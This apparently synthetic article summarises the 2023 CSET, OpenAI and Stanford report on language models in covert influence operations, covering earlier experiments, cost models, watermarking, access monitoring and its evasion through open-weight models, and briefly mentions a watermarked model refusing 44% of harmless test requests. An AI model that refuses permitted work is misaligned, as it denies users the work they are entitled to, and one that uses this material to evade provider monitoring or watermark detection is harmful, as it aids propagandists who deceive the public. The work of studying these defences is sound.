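# The 2023 CSET, OpenAI and Stanford report on language models and automated influence operations

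## How the report came to be written, 2019 to 2022

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), by Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, is a report on how AI systems that write text might change covert propaganda, and on what could reduce the harm. Its six authors worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which studies technology policy; at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT; and at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which investigated the abuse of online platforms. They surveyed countermeasures without endorsing any. The report came out in January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT, but they did most of the work before ChatGPT's release.

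### Influence operations before language models

Goldstein and colleagues define an influence operation as a covert or deceptive effort to influence the opinions of a target audience. The message can be true or false, and anyone can run the operation, from a foreign government to a local politician. The definition covers a ministry that argues its case through invented citizens, but not one that argues under its own name.

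The best-known case is the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian organisation whose staff posed online as Black Americans and as conservative American activists, and wrote directly to members of both groups. In 2016 it used Facebook accounts to organise protests and counter-protests outside an Islamic centre in Houston, aiming to activate people who already held strong views. Other operations try to persuade people, and some only try to distract them from an unwelcome story by flooding social media with rival theories or irrelevant posts, which nobody has to believe. An operation can also reduce trust in general. Even being exposed may then help the propagandist, because people who learn that some accounts are fake may start to doubt the real ones.

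How much these campaigns achieved is uncertain. The effect is clearest for the Houston protests, which would not have happened without the IRA. Goldstein and colleagues also cite the Soviet campaign of the 1980s that blamed the US government for creating HIV, and a 2005 study in which 27% of African Americans still believed the claim, though the study doesn't show how much of that belief came from Soviet propaganda rather than other reasons for the same suspicion. But the report also cites a study of Twitter users in late 2017 that found interacting with IRA accounts had no substantial effect on political attitudes. Researchers mostly count clicks and shares, which are poor measures of whether people changed their minds, so any forecast of what AI would add started from a poorly measured baseline.

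The authors described campaigns using the ABC framework, which the disinformation researcher Camille François set out in 2019. It divides a campaign into its actors (who is really behind it), their behaviour (the techniques they use, such as automated accounts or paid clicks) and the content they spread. The division is useful because a campaign can be genuine in one respect and fake in another. Real activists sometimes use fake accounts to seem more numerous, and paid accounts sometimes push an accurate article.

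The report names three limits on what earlier campaigns could do:

- **Resources.** Someone has to pay the writers and obtain the accounts. A poorly funded campaign is less likely to reach its target or attract press coverage.
- **Quality of the message.** Weak arguments persuade few people, and so do messages that contradict what the audience already believes or that sound foreign to it. This matters less if the aim is only to distract.
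- **Detectability.** Platforms look for influence operations and remove them. Meta and Twitter had taken down well over a hundred since 2016.

In practice, the three limits were connected. Writing is slow, so operators with too few writers reused text, which exposed them. Investigators call identical or near-identical posts from many accounts copypasta. Reused text exposed operators who published longer articles too. Inside Syria Media Center, a front run by Russian military intelligence, was exposed after its invented journalists began to plagiarise one another and an editor who had received a submission asked about it. Operators linked to the IRA later hired real freelance journalists for their own outlets, and some of the freelancers looked into who was employing them. A machine that could write fresh, idiomatic text for almost nothing would ease all three limits, so people who studied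 propaganda became interested in language models.

### What language models could do in 2022, and who could use them

A language model is an AI system that learns from a very large amount of text to predict the next word, and can then write new text on request. In 2022, training a leading model from scratch cost tens of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples, was far cheaper and could adapt the model to a particular task, style or language. Goldstein and colleagues thought fine-tuning was within reach of any state and of many firms and wealthy individuals. Training costs were also falling. In September 2022, the company MosaicML reported training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-3, which had cost millions in 2020, for under $500,000.

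The models of the time could write about 1,500 words at most, lost coherence over long passages, produced made-up facts and contained no information about events after their training. They also took some skill to use. A model given the question "What is 15 times 37?" might respond with another multiplication question, as if it were continuing a school exam.

Access to a model mattered as much as its ability. A developer could keep a model private, offer access through an API, or release an open-weight model (the report's word is "public"). With an API, customers send requests to the developer's servers, so the developer can monitor, limit or cut off their use. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it unobserved. The list below shows how some of the main models were available in the authors' survey of September 2022. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their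 count is a rough guide to its size.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | Google | 540 billion | Private |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | Private |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | API |
| OPT-175B | Meta | 175 billion | Copies for some researchers, under a licence that banned certain uses |
| BLOOM | BigScience | 175 billion | Open-weight |
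| GPT-NeoX | EleutherAI | 20 billion | Open-weight |

The strongest models were private or behind an API, while anyone could download a moderately capable one. In 2019, OpenAI had at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022) recounts that the company feared people would use it to impersonate others, write misleading news or automate spam and abuse. OpenAI later released the full model.

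### Early tests, 2019 to 2022

Several researchers had tested parts of the threat before the report appeared. Their results are now out of date, because the models they used were much weaker than today's, but they were most of the direct evidence the authors had.

Some of the earliest evidence came from *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020), which reported three survey experiments with news articles that GPT-2 had written. In one, GPT-2 continued the opening of a *New York Times* story about the seizure of a North Korean ship. Readers found the text from the smallest version of the model much less credible than the original story, but rated text from the medium and large versions about as credible, and in one case more so. Another experiment used immigration stories modelled on the Huffington Post, Fox News and the Associated Press, some with a notice that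 AI had written them. None of the stories changed readers' attitudes to immigration. Kreps and colleagues concluded that credible text does not necessarily persuade readers, at least on the topics they tried.

Automated campaigns also targeted government consultations. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. Most came from crude automated campaigns that swapped synonyms in a template, so analysts could identify them afterwards. Max Weiss, a Harvard student, wanted to know what would happen if the comments were all different. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes how, in October 2019, Weiss used a program built on the smallest version of GPT-2 to send a federal website 1,001 comments about Idaho's proposed changes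 to Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. They made up 55.3% of the 1,810 comments received, and Weiss then withdrew them. In a follow-up survey, 108 people, who had first practised on easier examples, classified the machine's comments correctly 49.63% of the time, no better than chance.

Goldstein and colleagues describe Weiss as a medical student and take the case as a sign that political actors could do the same. Weiss was a 21-year-old undergraduate, according to the *Harvard Gazette*'s *Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments* (2020), which if anything supports their point that the job took little expertise. But Weiss also found that the website did not check whether a human was submitting the form, and proposed adding a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that screens out bots. The George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center (2023) later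 judged that even ChatGPT was unlikely to bring new problems to the comment process, given the safeguards around that process.

In the largest test, in 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner emailed state legislators advocacy letters written by students and by GPT-3. The students wrote from the left and the right on six issues, and GPT-3 was given their letters as examples. Kreps and Kriner sent 32,398 emails; Goldstein and colleagues put the number of legislators at 7,132. In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, Kreps and Kriner report that response rates differed by only about 2% overall. They found no significant difference on gun control, health and education, while the model's letters got slightly fewer replies on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. Some letters contained errors, such as a "Rebecca Johnson" who claimed to be a single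 father, and at least one legislator noticed. A reply shows that an office took the letter for a real constituent's, or near enough, but not that the letter influenced anyone's vote.

In May 2021, CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* examined how GPT-3 might help with the work of a disinformation campaign like that of Russia's Internet Research Agency. According to Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021), the researchers found that no existing system could replace the whole agency, but that GPT-3 was powerful in the hands of experienced operators. The study's conclusion, quoted in Global Government Forum's *AI could scale up disinformation campaigns, researchers warn* (2021), was that the model could help them produce messages of moderate to high quality at a much greater scale than before. The 2023 report draws on this study to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones.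 The model did better at writing a few conservative tweets than at rewriting a news story to subtly favour a conservative view.

The last case was a stunt by Yannic Kilcher, who makes YouTube videos about AI research. He created GPT-4chan by fine-tuning GPT-J, an open-weight model, on posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for racist and misogynist content. In 2022 his bots used it to write more than 30,000 posts on the same board within a few days, according to The Gradient (2022). Kilcher also put the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, where people downloaded it over 1,400 times before the site disabled access. By early July, 360 people had signed a statement condemning the deployment, as Vee notes.

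Goldstein and colleagues took GPT-4chan as proof that people with few resources could already run such an operation. It is good evidence that one person could generate the text, but weaker evidence that one person could distribute it, because 4chan does not require user accounts. Kilcher pointed out that logins on most other sites would have defeated the same method. The bots varied their wording, which avoided the problem of copypasta, but users still grew suspicious because the bots posted so often, all over the board.

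These tests showed that AI text could pass for human writing in several settings, but they provided much less evidence about persuasion. The main evidence on persuasion came from an unpublished experiment by a team that included Goldstein, in which propaganda articles written by GPT-3 were nearly as persuasive as articles from real covert campaigns. In the GPT-2 study, by contrast, readers' opinions had not changed. The difference could be due to the model, the topics or the way each team measured opinion.

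### The workshop and the authors

In October 2021 the authors brought together 30 experts on disinformation, machine learning and policy for a two-day workshop. They based the report on a paper they had circulated beforehand, the workshop discussion and research over the following months. Many participants commented on a draft, but the authors did not claim to speak for them. OpenAI said the partners wanted to set out possible steps before anyone used language models for influence operations at scale.

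Josh Goldstein began the project as a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford and continued it at CSET, where Micah Musser and Katerina Sedova also worked. Renée DiResta was at the Stanford Internet Observatory. Girish Sastry worked for OpenAI, and Matthew Gentzel was a contractor there. *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns*, the team's summary for Stanford's website, says they combined specialists in online disinformation with machine learning experts so that the analysis would rest on trends in both fields.

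The team covered text rather than images, audio or video because disinformation researchers had studied text less than deepfakes, AI-written text seemed especially hard to recognise, and access to it was spreading quickly. They also left out censorship and other forms of information control, and did not assess what any particular government was likely to do. They called the whole exercise speculative.

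The authors warned that several of them worked for AI developers and that they did not represent many of the communities that influence operations might affect. The warning matters because OpenAI sold API access to GPT-3, so it had a commercial interest in how people compared controlled access with open release. The Decoder's *OpenAI tackles AI propaganda generated with tools like ChatGPT* observed that the company had a business to protect and a reason to avoid harsh regulation. Some of the evidence also came from researchers with ties to OpenAI. The company had given Kreps and colleagues early access to GPT-2 and employed one of them, Miles Brundage, who later took part in the workshop. None of this makes the findings wrong, and the authors did not hide it, but the report was not an independent assessment.

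The launch of ChatGPT made one part of the report partly out of date before it was published. Goldstein and colleagues had listed, among the things they could not predict, when easy-to-use tools for generating text would reach the public. They noted that propagandists widely adopted AI-generated profile pictures once websites made them easy to get, and might never have done so otherwise. In their table for 2022, they wrote that no free online tool could generate state-of-the-art text at scale. OpenAI launched ChatGPT free of charge in late November 2022, and within two months it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. The authors left the entry in, although they were still adding sources in mid-December, since one footnote cites a news story of 15 December. The entry was arguably still true of mass production, because ChatGPT was heavily moderated and its chat window was meant for one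 person at a time, but it was already out of date for a propagandist with no technical training who wanted a few good paragraphs.

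## What the report expected, and its cost calculation

Goldstein and colleagues expected language models to change influence operations in seven ways, which they grouped under actors, behaviour and content. Most of the seven depend on the claim that the models would make propaganda text much cheaper to produce.

### The seven expected changes

The report expected two changes in who runs influence operations. First, there would be more propagandists, and more varied ones, because people who had thought a campaign too expensive might start one if software could write the posts and help invent the personas. Second, firms for hire would become more important. Political actors were already outsourcing campaigns to marketing and PR companies, and a firm that automated its writing would have an advantage over its rivals. An AI developer that screens its customers will probably accept a marketing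 agency, because the agency has plenty of legitimate uses for a language model. The agency's client then benefits from the model without applying for access, and can blame the agency if the campaign is exposed.

On behaviour, the report expected larger campaigns, cheaper versions of existing tactics, and some new tactics. Campaigns would grow because the number of writers would no longer limit the number of posts. One existing tactic is cross-platform testing, in which operators try a message on one platform and watch the reaction before spreading it to others. Operators could use a language model to test many more versions.

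The new tactics would come from a model's ability to write on demand. A website could show each visitor an article written for their demographic group, or a chatbot could argue with people one to one while posing as a social media user or a customer support agent. Goldstein and colleagues took chatbots seriously partly because a study had found that talking to one could change people's intentions to get a Covid-19 vaccine. They were less sure about tailored articles. A website can already send different readers to different human-written articles, so the gain depends on how much more persuasive a closely tailored article is than a handful of good ones.

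The last two changes concern content. Messages would become more credible, especially those from operators who know little of their target's language or culture and give themselves away with the wrong slang. Propaganda would also become harder to discover, because a model words each post differently. Repeated text, or copypasta, had exposed many of the bot networks that operators used between 2014 and 2016 to make topics trend. After Twitter reduced the bots' influence on its trending list, some state operators switched to having people run more carefully developed personas. A language model could make large networks practical again and let a small group look much bigger than it is.

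The report expected investigators to respond by looking for other signals, and researchers have since found some. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) identified AI writing in a propaganda campaign partly from prompts the operators had left in the text and partly from repetition across documents. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) found that AI personas keep a very stable style, which helps an operator sustain them but may also help investigators recognise them.

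The report was more confident in some of these expectations than in others. It expressed "high confidence" only in the general judgment that language models would be useful for influence operations. It said that campaigns "will become easier to scale", but that chatbots and tailored articles "could" or "may" follow. It also described its projections as "not intended as explicit forecasts", although that remark introduced the discussion of how the technology would develop rather than the list of seven changes. Its conclusion placed the changes "in the medium term" but gave no probabilities or dates, so several of them are hard to test. For example, the statement that more actors "may" find propaganda attractive would be true even if none did.

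### When a model is cheaper than a writer

In 2020, participants in a workshop on GPT-3 disagreed about whether generating disinformation by machine would cost less than paying people to write it. Goldstein and colleagues addressed the question with a short calculation.

Suppose a campaign needs n posts. Its writers earn w per hour and each write L_h posts per hour, so one post costs w / L_h and the whole campaign costs:

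n × w / L_h

With a model, the staff review drafts instead of writing them. Let L_r be the number of drafts one person can review in an hour, c the cost of generating a draft, and p the share of drafts that are good enough to use. Each draft then costs c + w / L_r. The team needs 1/p drafts on average to get one usable post, so the campaign costs:

(n / p) × (c + w / L_r)

The generating cost c can be high if the propagandist trains a model from scratch and uses it for one short campaign. If the propagandist downloads an existing model, or reuses one across many campaigns, c falls towards the price of the electricity. Once c is negligible, n and w cancel out, and the model is cheaper whenever:

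L_r / L_h > 1 / p

The model saves money if a person can review enough drafts to find a usable one in less time than it takes to write a post. If 20% of drafts are usable, the person must be able to read more than five drafts in the time it takes to write one post.

If a campaign pays $20 an hour and each worker can write 10 posts or review 60 drafts in that time, a hand-written post costs $2.00 and reviewing a draft costs 33 cents. If a quarter of the model's drafts are usable, each usable post requires four reviews and costs $1.33. The table shows how the result changes with the model's quality.

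| Usable share of drafts (p) | Cost per post with the model | Saving against $2.00 by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3.33 | None; costs $1.33 more |
| 16.7% (one in six) | $2.00 | Break-even |
| 25% | $1.33 | $0.67 |
| 50% | $0.67 | $1.33 |
| 100% | $0.33 | $1.67 |

Because the wage cancels out, low wages shrink the difference in cost but don't change which method is cheaper. At $2 an hour, the saving at p = 25% would be about 7 cents a post. Very low wages could in principle make c matter again, but c has become tiny. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), researchers had a model debate people for about 15 minutes at a time, and the most expensive version cost less than half a cent per debate. They calculated that this was 28 to 45 times cheaper than paying people 50 to 80 cents an hour.

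The formula covers only the cost of the text. A campaign also needs an audience and accounts that look real, and it has to replace those accounts when platforms remove them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a single batch of AI-written posts in which some got tens of thousands of views and others almost none, probably because some of the accounts were much more popular. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) describes a way around both problems, which it calls cyborg propaganda. A central hub uses AI to write many distinct messages, and real volunteers post them from their own verified accounts.

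The formula also omits detection, which probably leads it to understate the model's value, since varied text may help accounts avoid removal for longer. It doesn't measure any effect on readers either. A post counts as usable if the operator is willing to publish it, whether or not anyone believes it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimated that winning a vote by chatbot would cost $48 to $74, compared with $100 for human persuasion. Nearly all of the chatbot cost comes from getting people to talk to it. A paid advertisement seen by 8,253 Meta users led to only 73 real conversations.

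### Musser's fuller cost model

In August 2023 Micah Musser, one of the report's six authors, put real figures into the calculation in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*. Musser (2023) used press reports about Russian operations for wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and quotas of 5 to 25 posts an hour. For the speed of reviewing, Musser had to rely on studies of programmers who use AI suggestions, and assumed that people review 2 to 10 times as fast as they write. Musser then ran the calculation 10,000 times with random values from these ranges.

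A hand-written post cost 44 cents on average, and a model started to save money once about 25% of its output was usable. The 95% range for this threshold was wide, from 12% to 51%, mostly because reviewing speed was uncertain. GPT-3 had probably passed the threshold already. In the propaganda experiment that the 2023 report relied on, 16 of the 18 articles GPT-3 wrote were relevant to the claim it was given, though relevance is a low standard for usable propaganda.

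Musser estimated that a model whose output was usable 75% of the time would save about $3 million (95% range $430,000 to $9.4 million) on a campaign of ten million tweets, roughly two-thirds of the cost of writing them. Some real campaigns have been larger. Musser estimated from data published by Twitter that accounts linked to Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had each posted at least 15 million tweets. But many of the Saudi posts were automated quotations from the Quran, which needed no writers.

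Musser also considered what happens if a developer monitors API use and bans propagandists. The model assumes that the operator's staff would need between half an hour and two hours to get around each ban. If the operator's only alternative is writing by hand, the developer would need about a 4% chance of catching each output to make the operator give up a model whose outputs are usable 75% of the time. That is a demanding standard because an operator might generate thousands of outputs a day.

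Open-weight models make monitoring much less costly for the propagandist, who can switch to one. Suppose the best open-weight model produces 90% as many usable posts as the monitored one. A detection rate of about 0.2% per output is then enough to make the propagandist switch, and monitoring can add less than $250,000 to the cost of a ten-million-tweet campaign. Musser's sensitivity analysis gives a much higher figure, $740,000, for two models whose outputs are usable 75% and 70% of the time. The two results are inconsistent, since a smaller gap between the models should mean a smaller cost, and Musser's own equation gives roughly $100,000 for that case. Either way, monitoring would push the propagandist towards a model that nobody can monitor, at a modest price.

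Musser calculated whether a state would gain by training its own model. He compared spending $600 to fine-tune an open-weight model whose output would be usable 85% of the time with spending $4.6 million on a model whose output would always be usable. The larger figure was an estimate of GPT-3's training cost. The more expensive model would save money only after about 410 million posts. One study estimated that the Chinese government fabricates 448 million comments a year, but many separate officials write them, so no single office would recover the investment. A better open-weight model might also appear before the state had recovered its money.

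This result assumes that people review every post. Without reviewers, a $4.6 million model would become cheaper than writing by hand after only 10.7 million posts. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* concluded in 2025 that fully automated production was feasible, even with small models. But that probably doesn't strengthen the case for training a model, because a state could also run a downloaded one without reviewers.

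Musser cautioned that cost only partly explains how operators behave. An agency whose budget depends on its headcount has little reason to replace staff, and deepfakes remained a minor part of Russian operations for years after the technology became available. In early 2023, networks of Twitter accounts were posting ChatGPT's standard refusal messages, apparently by accident. Their operators had chosen a convenient tool, although by Musser's calculation a fine-tuned open-weight model would often have been cheaper.

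### The five unknowns by late 2026

Goldstein and colleagues listed five "critical unknowns" that would determine how far propagandists adopted language models. One was when easy-to-use tools would reach the public, and ChatGPT's release settled that before the report came out. Some operators now use these tools for routine office work. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users who probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. They had ChatGPT write comments, edit images and polish their work reports, and asked it for code to automate logins.

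The report also left open whether anyone would invest heavily in language models. Developers did, and some released their models for anyone to download. At least one state has also invested in using them for propaganda. In February 2026, OpenAI reported on a Chinese law enforcement operation that ran locally installed models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, alongside thousands of fake accounts. The operation also employed at least hundreds of people, so cheap text had not removed the need for a large staff.

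The report also raised the question of whether propagandists would do better with models built for influence than with general ones. Most known cases so far involve general models, sometimes modified. The security company Recorded Future (2025) found that CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, was probably using two "uncensored" versions of Meta's small Llama 3 model on its own servers. This finding fits Musser's prediction that operators would adapt open-weight models rather than train their own. It doesn't show whether a purpose-built model would persuade more people, which is the harder question.

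The report's main concern about new capabilities was that ordinary research would produce models capable of persuasive long-form argument and dialogue. This has happened, and general-purpose chatbots can now match human persuaders, at least when people agree to talk to them. It is still unknown which abilities will emerge next.

The remaining question was whether governments or industries would develop norms against using language models for propaganda. AI companies ban the practice, but any wider norm has been too weak to stop several governments' operators. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, reports that the company closed accounts linked to Russian and Iranian campaigns. The Russian operators had used ChatGPT to help run a fake research centre aimed at Latin America. Yet Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and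 Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published was original work by local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

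## The four stages of intervention and the fourteen proposed measures

To use a language model in an influence operation, a propagandist needs a model that writes realistic text, reliable access to it, a way to spread the text, and an audience that the text can sway. Goldstein and colleagues treated these needs as a kill chain, meaning that defenders can stop an operation by blocking any one of them. They sorted fourteen possible measures by the stage at which each would act. They left out measures to deter people from running an operation, such as threats of retaliation, and measures to limit the harm once people believe the propaganda.

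### The four tests

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* assesses each measure for technical feasibility (whether anyone can build it, politics aside) and social feasibility (whether one organisation can act alone, has a reason to, and may do so under existing law). It also considers downside risk, such as censorship or bias against some languages, and impact (how far the measure would reduce the threat). These criteria often conflict. For example, removing all AI-written text from the internet would have an enormous impact but nobody could do it, while warning people about such text is easy but would achieve much less.

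| Stage | Measure | Promise | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Developers make output more detectable | Operations that use models become easy to discover | Technically hard; developers must coordinate |
| Model | Developers make models more fact-sensitive | Models become less useful for spreading falsehoods | Methods are immature; affects only some operations |
| Model | Developers spread radioactive data | AI text becomes easier to detect | Technically uncertain; may be easy to circumvent |
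| Model | Governments restrict the collection of training data | Fewer new models in places that comply | Needs strong political will |
| Model | Governments control AI hardware | Prevents some future models | Could raise international tensions and hurt legitimate firms |
| Access | Providers restrict use more strictly | Propagandists struggle to get the best models | Providers must coordinate; may hurt legitimate users |
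| Access | Providers adopt new norms for releasing models | Limits access to future models | Public models stay public; a few companies could gain too much control |
| Access | Providers close security holes | Prevents theft and tampering | Blocks only one route to a model |
| Spread | Platforms and AI providers identify AI content together | Better chance of detecting operations | Misses platforms that don't take part, and perhaps encrypted channels |
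| Spread | Platforms require proof of personhood | Raises the cost of an operation | Determined operators can often pass the tests |
| Spread | Bodies that rely on public input guard against AI content | Protects consultations | May discourage people from taking part |
| Spread | Industry widely adopts provenance standards | AI content becomes easier to detect | Needs coordination on a large scale |
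| Belief | Institutions run media literacy campaigns | Reduces the effect of operations | May reduce trust in legitimate content |
| Belief | Developers offer AI tools to readers | People find better information | Tools may be biased; people may rely on them too much |

The table leaves out the measure the authors considered most reliable for keeping large language models out of influence operations, which was not to build them. They thought this extremely unlikely to happen. They also saw that some of the listed measures could backfire. For example, a model that kept to the facts might be more persuasive than one that often lied, because successful propaganda usually starts from something true.

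The US government had already begun controlling hardware in October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Chinese companies have since released capable open-weight models anyway, including DeepSeek and Qwen.

### Detectable text and watermarks

Radioactive data is training data altered imperceptibly so that investigators can recognise the output of a model trained on it. Researchers at Meta had shown that this works for images, even when only 1% of the training data is radioactive. Goldstein and colleagues doubted that it would work as well for text. A social media post has only a few dozen words, which leaves much less room than an image does for changes that nobody notices. A pattern clear enough to identify a single post might also be clear enough for the operator to screen out. They thought investigators might, at best, be able to attribute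 large batches of text to a model.

The report also considers a version that would not need developers to cooperate. Researchers, media companies or governments could publish radioactive text across the web, where developers would collect it as training data. But this would mean secretly altering the public internet on a large scale, and developers who filter their data might remove the text.

Some companies have instead adopted watermarks, which are added while the model is writing. As Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) explain in *Watermarks Without Verification*, the model has several acceptable next words at each step, and a secret key makes some of them slightly more likely. Anyone who holds the key can count how often those words appear. Google has used a watermark of this kind, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini products since 2024. Anthropic said it would put a version of it into every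 Claude model released after 2 August 2026. On that date, the EU's AI Act began requiring providers to mark AI output in a form that machines can detect. About 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, had by then signed a voluntary code on how to comply.

Evidence of a watermark builds up word by word, so short texts remain a problem. The law firm Freshfields notes that the code requires watermarks only on free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, which is longer than many social media posts. The authors' doubts about short text have held up well. Longer texts are easier to mark, and the watermark largely survives light editing, though not thorough rewriting. Watermarking also has no effect on operators who use a model without it.

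The 2023 report identified few obvious downside risks in detectable models, provided false alarms were rare. Many Claude users disagreed. Some feared that the watermark would degrade the model's writing or code, or secretly identify them, and the business press reported cancelled subscriptions. Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models and found that it affected prose no more than changing the random seed did. They could not settle whether the watermark identified users, because a company could give each customer a different key and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

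Anthropic says its watermark can't be traced to a person or organisation. If so, an investigator who finds it can tell that Claude was involved, but not whose account produced the text, or whether Claude wrote it or only edited a human draft. OpenAI also built a text watermark but decided not to release it, partly because even a low error rate would wrongly flag a great deal of text.

Outsiders also struggle to confirm that a watermark is there. Anthropic promised a public detector, but it was not available for the tests in *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026), which instead looked for statistical traces by repeatedly asking Claude to write a number and then choose one of four fruits. A published test found nothing in ten set-ups. A redesigned test found a clear shift in the watermarked model and none in two others that Anthropic listed as unmarked at the time. But the watermarked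 model had refused 44% of the requests, and the refusals were uneven enough to make the planned result inconclusive. Anthropic later listed the other two models as marked, and one of them then showed a shift of the same size, which makes a watermark the more likely explanation. A platform that wants to check millions of posts can't work this way and needs the developer's detector.

### Restricting access

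Goldstein and colleagues listed five ways to restrict the use of a model behind an API. A provider could:

- ask customers to state their purpose, and cut them off if they depart from it;
- forbid apps that let other people enter whatever text they like;
- admit only trusted institutions;
- limit how much each user can generate, or review unusually heavy users;
- block certain kinds of request, as OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 did with political ones.

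OpenAI at first vetted what people planned to use GPT-3 for, but later replaced this with a faster, more automated sign-up. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* describes a collective action problem. Restrictions work only if enough providers adopt them, but each provider has a commercial reason not to burden its customers. Propagandists can then go to whichever provider is least strict. Even if every provider restricted access, propagandists could use a good enough open-weight model instead.

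The report also acknowledged that restrictions would concentrate power in a few companies and shut out people who could benefit from the models. AI research has depended on open sharing, and OpenAI drew serious criticism when it delayed the full release of GPT-2 and then sold access to GPT-3 instead of releasing it. The report argued that restrictions could still deny propagandists some savings while the best closed models were well ahead of the open ones. It mentioned staged release and safety reviews before publication as options, but did not say which release norms would be best.

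The lead of closed models now matters much less for written propaganda, since Russian and Chinese operators have used downloaded models. Musser found that monitoring adds only a modest cost for propagandists when a good open-weight model is available, and that finding looks more relevant than it did in 2023. It weakens the case for strict vetting, which would burden every legitimate customer but only inconvenience propagandists, because they have an alternative.

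Monitoring also produces evidence about influence operations. The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) notes that companies have caught foreign operations partly by watching for suspicious API use, and urges them to keep publishing what they find. OpenAI's reports on the accounts it has banned are among the best public sources on how propagandists use AI. An operator who runs a model privately leaves no such record with a provider.

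OpenAI now gives persuasion less attention in its planning for new models. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company tracks, included persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, lists three tracked categories, none of which is persuasion. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, for OpenAI to track a risk, it now has to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Political persuasion fits these criteria badly, since its effects are hard to measure and may build up slowly.

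OpenAI said it already prohibits the use of its products to manipulate political views. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion had been one of the best parts of the original framework and was missing from other companies' frameworks. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now regard persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. OpenAI can enforce the ban only against users it catches, whereas tracking persuasion was meant to show how persuasive a model had become.

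### Cooperation between platforms, AI providers and government

A social media company can see which accounts post a text, and an AI provider can see which customer generated it. Goldstein and colleagues suggested combining this information. The provider would store its models' output, and the platform would send it suspicious posts to compare. A match could identify the customer, whose other output could then help find fake accounts on other platforms. The researchers thought providers would accept this more readily than strict vetting, because it would not put off honest customers. But it would miss posts on encrypted channels, such as those on WhatsApp, and on platforms that refused to help.

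The authors called the US response to influence operations "fractured" and urged policymakers to create stronger ways of sharing information. The government has since dismantled much of what existed:

| Date | Office | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | State Department's Global Engagement Center | Congress did not extend its funding |
| February 2025 | FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force | Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded it |
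| April 2025 | R/FIMI, the remnant of the Global Engagement Center | Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed it |
| August 2025 | Foreign Malign Influence Center, part of the intelligence services | Director Tulsi Gabbard announced its reduction and absorption into other offices |

The FBI task force mattered most for this measure because it had occasionally passed information to social media platforms, as Lawfare notes. CBS News reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps states protect elections, also fired or put on leave at least a dozen people who worked against foreign interference. The Alliance for Securing Democracy described the Foreign Malign Influence Center as the last federal body dedicated to tracking foreign influence operations. In *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported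 in October that cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry was weakening ahead of the midterm elections.

Rubio justified the closure by saying that the Global Engagement Center had silenced and censored Americans. Its officials denied this, and Defense One (2025) reported that there was no evidence for it. The 2023 report listed censorship and politicisation among the risks of several measures, but its main concern about cooperation between platforms and AI providers was flagging the wrong accounts. It underestimated how vulnerable this kind of work was to political opposition.

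The Stanford Internet Observatory, one of the report's partners, faced the same opposition. In June 2024, Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reported that the Observatory was winding down and would stop studying elections. Conservative groups had sued it three times, alleging that it colluded with the government to censor speech, and Stanford had spent millions of dollars defending it. A House committee had also subpoenaed documents. Stanford denied that it had dismantled the Observatory because of outside pressure, and said the founding grants were running out. Stanford did not renew the contract of Renée DiResta, one of the report's six authors, who has since moved to Georgetown.

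That leaves more of the work to companies, which can stop at any time. In *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms* (October 2026), DiMolfetta reported that senior lawmakers wanted social media companies and AI developers to strengthen their safeguards against foreign influence campaigns and deceptive AI content.

### Proof of personhood and provenance

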